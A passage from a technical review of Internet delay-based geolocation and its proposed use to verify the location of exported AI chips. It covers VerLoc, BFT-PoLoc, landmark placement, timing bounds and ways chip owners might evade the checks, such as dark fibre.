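To choose a method, Weinberg and colleagues tested several on computers in known places, with help from 40 volunteers and 150 paid participants around the world. CBG's region contained the computer 90% of the time. A version of Octant without its router features missed about half the computers. Spotter, which converts each delay into a probability for every distance, did worst, with half its regions more than 10,000 km from the computer.

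CBG uses only the fastest routes in its calibration data. The more elaborate methods are also calibrated on slow, congested routes, so they underestimate how far a signal can travel in a given time and treat a long delay as a sign of a long distance. Weinberg and colleagues improved CBG by setting a minimum for the speed that calibration can produce and discarding any calibrated disc that didn't overlap the region calculated from the speed of signals in glass fibre. With these changes, CBG's predicted region contained every test computer, although the tests used the same computers that had revealed the problem.

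The results for the proxies were:

| Verdict | Meaning | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | Region entirely inside the claimed country | 989 (44%) |
| Uncertain | Region covers the claimed country and others | 642 (28%) |
| False | Region doesn't include the claimed country | 638 (28%) |

Of the servers with false locations, 401 weren't on the claimed continent. Most were in countries where server space is cheap and reliable. Timing alone would have left the locations of 995 servers uncertain, but the researchers settled 353 of them with other evidence, such as lists of data centres and shared network addresses.

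These results show that timing can catch crude lies about location on a large scale, but confirming that a server was in the claimed country was much harder. If all 642 uncertain servers were where their providers claimed, timing failed to confirm 39% of the servers whose locations were stated truthfully. The true share is probably lower, since some of the uncertain servers may have been elsewhere.

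The study covered providers that advertised false locations, but it didn't test any that deliberately delayed their replies. Such delays could have enlarged the regions and changed some verdicts of "false" to "uncertain".

### When the landmarks may be dishonest

All of these methods rely on trusted landmarks, but some networks have nobody who can run them. Tor and Nym, for example, protect their users' anonymity by passing traffic through independently run machines in several countries, so that no one government can watch the whole route. Blockchains also benefit from spreading out their machines, but Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues (2026) point out that the machines tend to cluster where computing and fast connections are available. If a network rewards operators for choosing unusual places, they have a reason to lie about their location, and the only landmarks may be other operators'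 machines.

Unlike a dishonest host, a dishonest landmark can report a time that is too short. One such report can shrink a disc until it excludes an honest host's true location, or help a dishonest host pass.

Shmatikov and Wang showed in 2007 that a few landmarks are enough to verify a wireless device's location, even if some collude with the device, provided that the device can only change its apparent distance to all landmarks by the same amount. An Internet host can delay its reply to each landmark by a different amount, so Internet methods rely on many landmarks, most of them honest.

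### VerLoc

Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, describe a system in which the machines of a network, called nodes, check each other:

1. Each node publishes its public key, its network address and the location it claims.
2. The network then generates a random number. A hash of this number and a node's key selects 50 other nodes as its references. If node X selects node Y, then X also becomes a reference for Y, so nearly all nodes end up with at least 80. Nobody can choose friendly references, because the keys are fixed before the random number exists.
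3. A node and its reference each send the other 200 timed messages and publish the shortest round-trip time. Each message contains a new random number that the reply must repeat, so a node can't answer early.
4. Anyone can then estimate a node's position. The calculation averages the two directions, converts the delays into distances, and adjusts a guessed position until it fits these distances as well as possible.
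5. To check the country, VerLoc overlaps discs at glass-fibre speed and scores each point in the overlap by how well it fits the delays. The country with the highest total score has to match the claimed one.
6. Finally, VerLoc calculates a *confidence score*, which is the share of references for which the delays in both directions imply a plausible speed over the claimed distance. It rejects nodes that score below 0.2.

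Delay can distort the position estimated in step 4, and the confidence score is meant to detect this. Two dishonest nodes can report any times they like for each other, but a dishonest node can't shorten the time an honest reference measures. If it claims to be 200 km from that reference but is really 900 km away, the connection looks implausibly slow. A false location usually causes many such mismatches. The threshold has to be as low as 0.2 because networks are so noisy that even honest nodes fail this test with more than half of their references.

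#### How many dishonest nodes it tolerates

Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 nodes in 15 European countries. With no dishonest nodes, VerLoc had a median error of 103 km and identified the right country in 92% of cases. They then made some nodes claim to be in another country and manipulate their times to match wherever they could. With 50 dishonest nodes, between a third and a half of the false claims succeeded without the confidence score, and none succeeded with it.

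The results for larger numbers of dishonest nodes show how the system begins to fail:

| Dishonest nodes | False claims accepted | Honest nodes with too low a score | Honest nodes confirmed in their country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 815 of 950 (86%) |
| 10% | 0 | 2 | 756 of 900 (84%) |
| 20% | 0 | 23 | 627 of 800 (78%) |
| 25% | 0 | 58 | 555 of 750 (74%) |
| 30% | 3 | 105 | 476 of 700 (68%) |

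Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc tolerates up to about 20% dishonest nodes. Above that, it still rarely clears a false location, but more honest nodes fail. Even with 5% dishonest nodes, 135 honest nodes had a high enough score but appeared to be in the wrong country. An error of 100 km can put a node from a small country across the border, and VerLoc placed Dutch nodes in Belgium with a probability of 21%. In Spain, 95% of the failures involved nodes whose references were mostly in one direction.

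The simulated attackers picked their false locations at random. An operator would probably claim a place just across a border, where the delay mismatches are smaller.

#### The live test

A simplified version of VerLoc ran on the Nym network in 2021. For 943 European nodes, the median error was 60 km and the mean was 178 km. Each error is the distance between the estimated location and the town the operator named, so it includes any mistake or lie by the operator. Using 40 references instead of 80 changed the median by less than half a kilometre.

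Kohls and Diaz assumed that nobody was manipulating the measurements in the live test, so the 20% figure comes only from simulation. The live results also suggest that the simulated false alarm rate was too low. When Kohls and Diaz applied the 0.2 threshold to the live data, with a more generous allowance for slow connections, a third of the nodes still scored too low. These nodes had a median error of 256 km, against 55 km for the others, so the score identified unreliable results, but many of these nodes may simply have had bad connections.

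### BFT-PoLoc

*BFT-PoLoc* uses distance limits throughout instead of estimates. The "B" stands for Byzantine, a computer-science term for participants who may break the rules in any way they like. Its check has five steps:

1. The prover claims a location, and the system selects all landmarks within 2,000 km of it.
2. Each landmark exchanges 20 signed messages with the prover and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
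3. The landmark converts this time into the greatest distance at which the prover could be. It uses a curve through the farthest servers that it has reached in each amount of time, which fits the data more closely than CBG's straight line.
4. For every compass direction from the claimed location, the system calculates how far away the prover could be according to each landmark. It ignores the smallest of these limits, in case they come from dishonest landmarks.
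5. The largest remaining distance in any direction is the *uncertainty*. The system accepts the claim if this is below a threshold.

Step 4 uses the geometry of a disc. Let $\tilde{d}$ be the distance from the landmark to the claimed location, $\hat{d}$ the greatest distance from the landmark to the prover, and $\varphi$ the angle between the direction in question and the direction that leads straight away from the landmark. The limit in that direction is

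$R = \sqrt{\hat{d}^2 - \tilde{d}^2 \sin^2\varphi} - \tilde{d}\cos\varphi$

If the claimed location is 300 km from the landmark and the prover is at most 500 km from the landmark, the prover could be up to 200 km beyond the claimed location, 400 km to either side of it, or 800 km from it in the direction of the landmark.

If at most two landmarks are dishonest, the system ignores the two smallest limits in each direction and uses the third. At least one of the three smallest must come from an honest landmark, so the third can't be less than the prover's true distance. This is the main step in proving that even a lying prover is never farther from its claimed location than the uncertainty. But the proof requires honest landmarks never to underestimate a distance. The curve in step 3 guarantees this only if the prover's connection is no faster than those used for calibration, so the proof depends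 on much the same assumption as Gondree and Peterson's check.

#### Accuracy and false alarms

The test used 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the US as honest provers. The landmarks were 22 or 37 machines in commercial data centres, or 450 RIPE Atlas devices.

| Landmarks | Honest provers with uncertainty below 100 km | Below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

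The false claims came from 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that claimed to be in the US. Every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a threshold at that distance rejected them all. With 450 landmarks, that threshold also rejected 5% of the honest provers. Raising it to 1,500 km reduced the share of honest provers rejected to 2%, but accepted a tenth of the false claims.

An uncertainty just under 1,000 km is still too large to tell Seoul from Qingdao.

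Using a VPN made false claims easier to detect. The distant prover must sign the reply itself, so passing messages through a US server only lengthens the trip. In a test with eight provers in Europe and South America, the lowest uncertainty was about 5,000 km without a VPN and rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst cases with a VPN.

#### What dishonest landmarks cost

The proof works for whatever share of dishonest landmarks the designers allow for, but in practice the tolerable share was small. The smallest distance limits usually come from the landmarks with the best connections to the prover, so ignoring them discards the most useful measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* concludes that the system withstands 2% dishonest landmarks, with a 12% error rate in classifying provers. It suggests that up to 10% might be acceptable if the system also ignores a 60-degree range of directions around the one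 with the greatest uncertainty, which reduces false alarms but leaves a sixth of all directions unchecked.

The live system also trusted the landmarks during calibration, so a dishonest landmark could distort the curves by misreporting its own location. A version that filters out suspicious calibration data ran only in simulations. The main tests used ordinary pings because the RIPE Atlas provers couldn't run the signing software. These tests included no provers with private links.

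In the main tests, with 450 landmarks and a threshold of 1,000 km, the calibrated curve cleared 95% of honest provers, compared with about 85% for CBG's straight lines and about 67% for a bound at glass-fibre speed. Replacing the curve with the fibre-speed bound would raise false alarms from about 5% to 33%, but a prover could beat that bound only with a medium that carries signals faster than glass.

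## The proposals to locate AI chips (2024 to 2025)

Unlike most of the hosts in these tests, advanced AI chips each have a key locked inside them for attestation. In 2024, researchers at two think tanks proposed using this key to check where exported chips are.

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed building a security module into every high-end AI chip. This small processor would stop the chip from working unless its firmware (its built-in software) was up to date and the chip had a current operating licence, where the rules required one. Location verification was one of several possible uses for the module. In May, IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne. Aarne had also co-written the CNAS report.

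### Locating any chip, or only excluding a country

Brass and Aarne split the task into two problems. The first, which they call the general problem, is to locate any chip well enough for every use a regulator might have, such as comparing chips with a registry, finding stolen ones, or noticing a large cluster that someone could be using to train an AI model. The narrower anti-smuggling problem is to show that a chip isn't in a restricted country.

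They thought the general problem needed more research. Detecting clusters, for example, would be impractical if the possible region were more than several kilometres across, and timing over the Internet rarely locates a chip that precisely. They considered the anti-smuggling check "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible". The check needs only a distance bound, so an owner can't pass it by delaying the replies.

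IAPS also describes a check that tracks how long a chip takes to answer a landmark, without converting that time into distance. If the time has been about the same for months and suddenly changes, someone may have moved the chip. A new network route could also change the time, so a change is only a reason to investigate further. A steady time is weak evidence that the chip hasn't moved, because an owner who plans to move it can adjust the delay to hide the move.

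### The exchange, step by step

The 2024 paper only sketches the cryptography. A later outline from IAPS, which draws on interviews with researchers including Abdou, Kohls and Weinberg, fills in much of the procedure. Combined with the signed challenge in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, it works like this:

1. **Key.** The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in the chip's security module and issues a signed certificate for it.
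2. **Connection.** The chip's server contacts a landmark over the Internet. The chip and the landmark prove their identities to each other and set up an encrypted connection.
3. **More landmarks.** The first landmark passes the chip's network address to others within range of the location that the owner has claimed.
4. **Challenge.** Each landmark sends a new random number and starts its clock.
5. **Signed reply.** The chip signs the number with its secret key. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
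6. **Repetition.** Each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
7. **Decision.** The landmarks convert these times into distances and combine them. If the possible region includes a restricted country, the system tries again over hours or days before anyone treats the result as suspicious.

Sending more messages raises the chance that at least one gets through without queuing. If one in ten does, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 88%. But messages sent in quick succession often meet the same congestion, so it helps to repeat the test the next day. Neither kind of repetition helps when a chip is at its declared location but its traffic always takes a detour.

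Extra attempts are safe if the verifier uses a true distance bound, because repeating a measurement cannot make a signal travel faster than light. They are less safe with the calibration that the later outline recommends, which is based on *BFT-PoLoc*. In that method, the landmarks fit a curve that lies above about 95% of their test measurements and use it as the maximum possible distance for each delay. The other 5% or so came from farther away than the curve allows. A diverted chip with an equally good connection could therefore be falsely cleared, and each new attempt gives it another chance of a fast reply.

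Data-centre firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside, so the exchange also needs the owner to let its messages through. Some high-security data centres have no Internet connection, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists them as an open problem.

#### The processor next to the chip

Most AI chips can't run this exchange by themselves because the server's ordinary processor, the host CPU, handles the network connection. According to the later IAPS outline, the CPU should only relay messages that the AI chip has signed, and must have no way to copy the chip's key or use it remotely.

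Suppose the CPU is 50 km from a landmark and the AI chip is another 3,000 km away. If the CPU could answer the timed messages, the landmark would compute a distance bound that was correct for the CPU but too small for the chip. An encrypted connection wouldn't prevent this, because the CPU could answer over the same connection once the chip had proved its identity. If every timed reply needs the chip's signature on a new number, the message has to travel the extra 3,000 km and back, which adds at least 20 ms. According to the outline, newer products with the CPU and AI chip side by side are safer, since the two can't be far apart.

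IAPS thought a firmware update could probably add the exchange to existing chips, because NVIDIA and AMD chips already have security processors. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) noted that NVIDIA's H100 attestation software, then in early access, might already provide the core of the exchange.

### Who starts, and whose clock counts

The 2024 IAPS paper mostly describes the chip sending the first message, which contains the current time. A landmark that relied on that time would have to trust the chip's clock. Brass and Aarne treat the choice as an implementation detail and note that the system can use the landmark's clock alone.

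In the later outline, the chip's side opens the connection but the landmarks do the timing. This is convenient for the owner because their server needs only one landmark's address to begin. Avellar and Grunewald would add a legal prompt, in which BIS periodically asks exporters or the chips' users to start a check with the nearest landmark.

The chip could also do the timing. CNAS explains that a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark could slow itself down whenever it failed to show that it was outside a restricted region, without waiting for an official to act. This requires much stronger security on the chip, because the owner, who may be trying to cheat, controls the hardware that takes the measurement. If the owner could make the chip's clock run at half speed, an 8 ms round trip would be measured as 4 ms, and the distance bound would be half as large as it should be.

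The landmark would also have to prove its identity to the chip. Otherwise the owner could put a fake landmark in the next room, and the chip would calculate that it was close to a trusted server. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that authenticated network connections can verify that a ping is genuine.

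### A chip that reports only "allowed"

Anyone who runs a landmark that times a chip can tell roughly where the chip is, and some owners will object. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reveal less. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which checks everything that goes in or out. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys.

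A FlexHEG device could contact a landmark without identifying itself, time the reply on its own clock and calculate a distance bound. It would then sign a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area" and send the verifier only that statement, not the distance. The landmark would still receive a network address to reply to, though, and this might identify the data centre.

If the landmark does the timing instead, an honest owner can keep the device's location partly private by delaying its reply, since delay can only enlarge the distance bound. Suppose a landmark is 600 km from the nearest restricted border and the device could answer in 1 ms. At the speed of light in a vacuum, that reply would place the device within 150 km of the landmark. A reply just before 4 ms would place it only within 600 km, which is still enough to show that it is outside the restricted area.

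FlexHEG devices could also enforce a location rule by restricting themselves when they can't reach a trusted landmark. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmarks could then disable a particular device by refusing to answer it. Anonymous messages make it harder to single out a device, unless the landmarks refuse all anonymous messages. As another protection, the device could accept landmarks run by several states.

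These devices don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that once they do, adding location verification would probably take less than a year. It also suggests that strong FlexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could control what a chip does wherever it was. The chip needs much less for a landmark to time its signed reply, basically just a key that the owner can't extract.

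### Where the landmarks have to be

A landmark can clear a chip only if the distance bound is shorter than the distance to the nearest restricted territory. IAPS writes this coverage rule as

$\min \lVert L - R \rVert > D$

where $D$ is the distance bound, $R$ is any restricted place and $L$ is the location that the regulator wants to cover. The rule is safe only if we measure from the landmark, because that is the centre of the disc. Suppose a landmark is 550 km from a border and an honest chip is 1,000 km from it. If the reply gives a bound of 700 km, the chip itself is far enough from the border to satisfy the formula. But the disc around the landmark extends 150 km across the border, so the reading can't clear the chip.

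We can also work out how slow a reply can be. Let the landmark be $x$ km from the chip and $s$ km from the nearest restricted territory, and let the round trip take $k$ times as long as it would in a perfectly straight glass fibre. The bound at glass-fibre speed is $kx$, so the landmark clears the chip if

$k < s/x$

At vacuum speed the bound is $1.5\,kx$, and the condition becomes $k < \frac{2}{3}(s/x)$.

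CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia that checks chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. Perth is about 3,000 km from Jakarta and 5,600 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China. If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in glass fibre, a chip in Jakarta would pass if its replies took less than 56 ms, or 1.87 times the ideal time. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum lowers the limit to about 37 ms, or 1.24 times the ideal. By the 4/9 rule of thumb, ordinary Internet traffic takes about 1.5 times the ideal, so a typical connection would pass the fibre-speed test and fail the stricter one. A landmark in Jakarta would make both tests easy to pass, but someone would have to run a trusted server there.

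The ratio $s/x$ explains how Brass and Aarne distribute their landmarks. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are so far from China and Russia that several landmarks in each would probably be enough. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark might cover only one large city or a small region. The later IAPS outline proposes particularly dense coverage in Taiwan and near the border between the Koreas.

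Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum reduces a landmark's maximum useful distance by a third and the area it covers by more than half, so covering the same territory would require roughly 2.25 times as many landmarks.

### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

Brass and Aarne illustrate the anti-smuggling check with real timings between data centres. In one scenario, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in central Tokyo. In the other, it resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark in both scenarios is in Osaka. IAPS gives one-way times, which are half the round-trip times.

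| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Actual distance from Osaka | about 400 km | about 1,370 km |
| One-way time | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Round-trip time | 9.33 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Bound at glass-fibre speed | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Bound at vacuum speed | about 1,400 km | about 7,270 km |

Brass and Aarne use the speed of light in glass fibre and conclude that the Tokyo chip can't plausibly be in China. They are right, but the margin is much smaller than the distance to Shanghai suggests. The nearest Chinese territory to Osaka is the eastern tip of Jilin province, about 955 km away, so the 933 km disc around Osaka ends little more than 20 km short of China.

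Small details could use up that margin. The timings are for ordinary pings, and the formula doesn't allow for the time a chip needs to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the disc's radius, so the disc would reach China if signing and relaying took more than about a fifth of a millisecond and the verifier didn't subtract it. The usual figure of 200 km per millisecond is also slightly too low. Light travels about 204 km per millisecond in glass with a refractive index of 1.468, which is typical of long-distance fibre, and this alone adds nearly 20 km. But the timings are averages, and a verifier who kept the shortest of 20 might get a smaller disc.

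The disc includes much of eastern North Korea. Brass and Aarne acknowledge this in a footnote but think it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 ms, because the country has so few connections to the Internet. They add that such traffic would look odd in other ways, such as its route or source address. They may well be right, but the timing alone doesn't rule out North Korea, and their conclusion depends on a judgement about the country's network.

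If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the honest chip in Tokyo fails, because the disc's radius grows to about 1,400 km and the disc includes Shanghai, Dalian and Shenyang. To match the Tokyo reading from Shanghai, a signal would have to cover the straight-line distance at about 98% of that speed. No glass fibre can do this, and even a hollow-core fibre would have to run almost perfectly straight under the sea. From the tip of Jilin, the nearest part of China, the signal would need to travel at only about 205 km per millisecond, barely faster than light in glass. The fibre-speed test therefore has a much larger margin of safety against a chip in Shanghai than against one in Jilin.

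The chip in Shanghai fails at either speed. Its replies took about three and a half times as long as a straight glass fibre would need, so the disc of possible locations covers most of China. Even if the owner leased dark fibre and cut the round trip to about 14 ms, the distance bound would still be about 1,370 km and the chip would still fail. Such private lines, which IAPS lists as a way to make a chip seem closer than it is, have that effect only if the landmarks use calibrated distances.

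A chip can fail the test without being in China. For a chip in Manila, about 2,650 km from Osaka, a round trip over an ordinary connection would take about 40 ms, not much less than the Shanghai reading. Brass and Aarne therefore say only that the verifier can't rule out China and should investigate.

The Tokyo chip's failure is a false alarm. IAPS guessed, without giving a dataset, that more than half of honest checks might end this way at vacuum speed. The paper also proposes *region locking*, in which a chip stops working or slows down if it can't verify its location. If false alarms were that frequent, region locking at vacuum speed would stop or slow most honest chips. The later IAPS outline says that nobody should use automatic penalties until thorough tests have shown the system to be accurate and secure.

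In this case, another landmark would help more than a better formula. No part of China, North Korea or Russia is within 900 km of Tokyo, so if the chip replied to a landmark there in under 6 ms, it would have to be outside all three countries, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A server in the same city as the landmark can usually reply that quickly.

### Several dozen servers for under a million dollars

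Brass and Aarne estimated that at most several dozen landmarks would cover the world for the anti-smuggling check, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a footnote, they estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative.

These figures are roughly consistent. Over three years, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000, and 50 would cost $375,000 to about $1.1 million. If assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum required 2.25 times as many landmarks, 81 would be needed instead of 36, and they would cost about $600,000 to $1.8 million, which is still tiny compared with the value of the chips.

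However, the per-server figures cover only the servers. A working system would also need firmware from the chip designers, a detailed cryptographic protocol and people to follow up alarms. The number of landmarks is also uncertain because it came from what the paper calls initial investigations. CNAS repeated the cost estimate in December 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeated both the cost and the number of landmarks, calling the IAPS paper the most detailed analysis. Neither made a new estimate, so neither adds evidence for these figures.

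More ambitious uses would need many more landmarks. According to the later IAPS outline, researchers have achieved accuracy within about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the US. This overstates the US result, because only 45% of honest provers in that test had an uncertainty below 100 km.

The outline suggests renting servers from existing cloud companies, which would save money. But some of those companies carry traffic over private networks that can add delay, so the verifier should choose data centres with direct connections to the Internet providers that the chips' owners use.

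### Which owners the check would stop

Whether a system like this is secure enough depends on how hard the owner will try to beat it. CNAS's January report distinguished three kinds of setting, and IAPS applied them to location:

| Setting | The owner | IAPS's examples | What IAPS expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on cheating and strongly wants to avoid discovery | US technology companies | Even an insecure check deters them |
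| Covertly adversarial | Will spend a lot but still wants to avoid discovery | International shell companies | The check probably deters them, because a false location has to stay believable all the time |
| Openly adversarial | Will spend a great deal and doesn't mind discovery | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | The check raises their costs and sometimes exposes them |

Brass and Aarne compare the check to a spam filter, which is useful although skilled spammers get past it. They also acknowledge that most earlier timing methods came from research on cloud storage, where the likely cheater is a company trying to save money. They place that company in the mildest category of cheater. Export controls target people who will go further. If the allegations about replica servers in the Super Micro case are true, the smugglers made a real effort to avoid discovery, which would put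 them in the middle category.

A chip can also move from one category to another when it changes hands. A shell company in Malaysia has reason to fear discovery, but once the chip is in China, its new owner may not care what a US agency thinks and can ignore the landmark's messages. A verifier would notice the lack of response but couldn't tell from it where the chip was. It would need a registry showing who bought the chip, and some way to impose a penalty. In December 2024, CNAS suggested applying that pressure through export approvals. The US could normally approve sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and normally refuse them otherwise.

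All of this assumes that the secret key stays in the chip. IAPS called its system a "pure-software" solution for the near future, but software can't protect a key from someone who opens the chip. In January 2024, CNAS had warned that commercial security features generally aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to harden them. Its December paper cited NVIDIA's statement that the H100's protections weren't meant to handle sophisticated physical attacks. IAPS's near-term timetable is compatible with CNAS's estimate if the early version is meant for owners who won't attack the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, though with relatively low precision.

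*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a conference paper by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by a *hardware fingerprint*, a set of measurable features of the chip itself, instead of a stored key that its owner could extract. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a real system would have to distinguish far more chips. It would also have to tie the fingerprint to the timed reply. Otherwise, a nearby machine could answer the landmark while the real chip supplied its fingerprint from abroad.

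## What precision survives when the owner cheats (2024 to 2026)

A landmark can apply the distance bound as a time limit. A chip that replies within the limit passes, and any other chip needs a closer look. The limit has to be long enough for an honest chip to meet but too short for a diverted chip to meet even with the fastest connection physics allows, and near some borders no limit satisfies both conditions.

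### A time limit that clears only honest chips

The rule below extends IAPS's coverage rule to allow for timing uncertainty. It is a new calculation based on the distance bound and doesn't come from any of the published proposals.

Suppose an honest chip is $a$ km from the landmark, and its traffic goes through glass fibre along a route $k$ times as long as the straight line. The round trip takes 1 ms for each 100 km of route, or $ka/100$ ms in total. The chip also needs time to produce its reply. Let $t_p$ be the shortest time in which any chip of that kind could do so, and let $u$ be the timing uncertainty, which is the most that queues, slow signing and everything else can add to the honest chip's best reply. That reply arrives no later than

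$t_p + ka/100 + u$

Now let $b$ be the distance in km from the landmark to the nearest forbidden place. At best, a cheating owner there has a perfectly straight link at the speed of light in a vacuum and a chip that answers in the minimum time. The reply can't arrive before

$t_p + 2b/300$

A limit that clears the honest chip and no forbidden one has to fall between these two times, so the honest chip's time must be the shorter one. Rearranging gives

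$a < \frac{100}{k}\left(\frac{2b}{300} - u\right)$

This is how close the landmark has to be to the honest chip. The minimum processing time cancels out because both chips need it, but the verifier still has to know it to set the limit. A verifier who doesn't know it has to assume it is zero, so all of the honest chip's processing time counts as uncertainty.

If $u$ is at least $2b/300$, no honest chip can pass, even one beside the landmark. Each millisecond of uncertainty therefore adds 150 km to the distance from the landmark within which a chip in forbidden territory can't be ruled out.

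### Gdansk and Seoul

The table shows how far an honest chip can be from a landmark in Gdansk that has to exclude Kaliningrad, and from one in Seoul that has to exclude Qingdao. It assumes that routes are 1.5 times as long as the straight line, which matches the 4/9 rule of thumb. It is also close to the ratio in an IAPS example, where a message from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm and Munich and travels 11,050 km, 1.47 times the straight-line distance of 7,500 km.

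| Distance to the forbidden place | Timing uncertainty | Limit if the cheater's link is as fast as light in a vacuum | Limit if the cheater has only straight glass fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km (Gdansk and Kaliningrad) | 0 | 44 km | 67 km |
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 11 km | 33 km |
| 600 km (Seoul and Qingdao) | 0 | 267 km | 400 km |
| 600 km | 0.5 ms | 233 km | 367 km |

For the last column, $2b/200$ replaces $2b/300$.

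The time limit in Gdansk is only two-thirds of a millisecond, so half a millisecond of uncertainty uses up three-quarters of it and shrinks the area that the landmark can cover to a sixteenth of its size. In Seoul, where the limit is 4 ms, the same uncertainty matters much less.

These figures are optimistic because they use the distances between cities, and a smuggler could put the chip closer to the border. Russian territory begins about 65 km from Gdansk, on the Vistula Spit. At that distance, a landmark in Gdansk can clear chips within 29 km with no uncertainty, and can't clear any with half a millisecond of uncertainty. China is closest to Seoul near the mouth of the Yalu river, about 350 km away, which reduces the 267 km in the table to 156 km. If the landmark also has to exclude North Korea, about 40 km from Seoul, the limit is 18 km with no uncertainty, and half a millisecond again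 makes the check impossible.

The best place for a landmark is as close to the honest chip as possible. Moving it away from the chip to get farther from the border doesn't help. If we move a landmark from right beside the chip to a point 1 km farther from both the chip and the border, the honest round trip gets 0.015 ms longer, but the cheater's gets only 0.0067 ms longer. Even over a perfectly straight glass fibre, the honest round trip would grow by 0.01 ms.

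A detour like the one between Porto and Lisbon would make the test fail here. If traffic between a chip and a landmark in Gdansk goes through Warsaw, about 280 km away, the round trip takes at least 5.6 ms, more than eight times the limit for excluding Kaliningrad.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed connections from 169 RIPE Atlas devices to a rented server with an NVIDIA B200 chip. They excluded one device because its impossibly short time suggested that its registered location was wrong. The shortest remaining round trip was 0.79 ms, which puts the server within 79 km of the device at glass-fibre speed, or about 119 km at vacuum speed. A bound of that size around Seoul would exclude China, but one around Gdansk would not exclude Kaliningrad. For an older V100 chip elsewhere, the smallest bound was 298 km at glass-fibre speed,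 or about 447 km at vacuum speed. A 447 km bound around Seoul would not exclude the nearest part of China.

Alpay and Alpay attribute the difference to the landmarks, which were dense around the B200, while the V100's nearest landmark was farther away. Neither chip signed anything, and a signed reply would have taken longer.

### What a faster connection can gain

An owner who wants a diverted chip to pass has to make its replies arrive sooner. The table shows the shortest round-trip time over several kinds of link for a chip 600 km from the landmark, excluding equipment delays at each end.

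| Link | Shortest round trip over 600 km |
|---|---|
| Internet route 1.5 times as long as the straight line | 9.0 ms |
| Satellite 550 km up, above the midpoint | 8.4 ms |
| Straight glass fibre | 6.0 ms |
| Straight hollow-core fibre | just over 4.0 ms |
| Straight chain of radio towers | just over 4.0 ms, plus delay at each tower |
| Light in a vacuum | 4.0 ms |

If the chip has to sign each reply itself, a proxy near the landmark helps a cheating owner only if it connects to the chip over a faster route than the public Internet offers.

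*Dark fibre* is such a route. IAPS put the cost of leasing a single strand at very roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. One strand can carry the replies of every chip in a data centre. For 10,000 chips, the higher figure comes to less than $12 per chip per month, so cost wouldn't deter a large smuggler. Many likely cheaters probably have access to some dark fibre already. But the strand has to reach the permitted country and join another network near the landmark, so the owner needs equipment there and an operator willing to lease the line, and investigators could look for both.

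IAPS said in 2024 that existing research hadn't calculated how much closer a fast link could make a device appear. The table gives the maximum effect for a chip 600 km away. If the verifier converts delay into distance using the 4/9 rule of thumb, the chip appears to be 600 km away over an ordinary route, 400 km over straight glass fibre and 267 km over a link at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the verifier instead assumes that signals travel at the vacuum speed of light, a fast link can't make the chip appear closer than it is.

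Cheating distorts location estimates more. IAPS expects that faster replies would usually shift an estimate towards the area with the most landmarks and shrink the region around it, making the false location look more certain than the true one did. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delay moved an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected, and smaller moves were harder to detect.

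*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls dedicated spoofing infrastructure at large scale a theoretical concern. But dark fibre is an ordinary commercial product, and Avellar and Grunewald still listed it in September 2026 as a way to evade the check. They recommend a central chip registry and dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely. A registry makes evasion harder because the owner has to imitate one registered site instead of any permitted place.

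#### Hollow-core fibre and satellites

Hollow-core fibre used to lose too much light for long links. Early versions lost about 1.2 decibels per km, according to *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026), so only about a trillionth of the light was left after 100 km. Glass fibre loses about 0.14 decibels per km at best, which leaves 4% over the same distance. A newer kind of hollow-core fibre has achieved a lower loss than glass, though *Beyond Silica Assumptions* notes that this was a single reported measurement.

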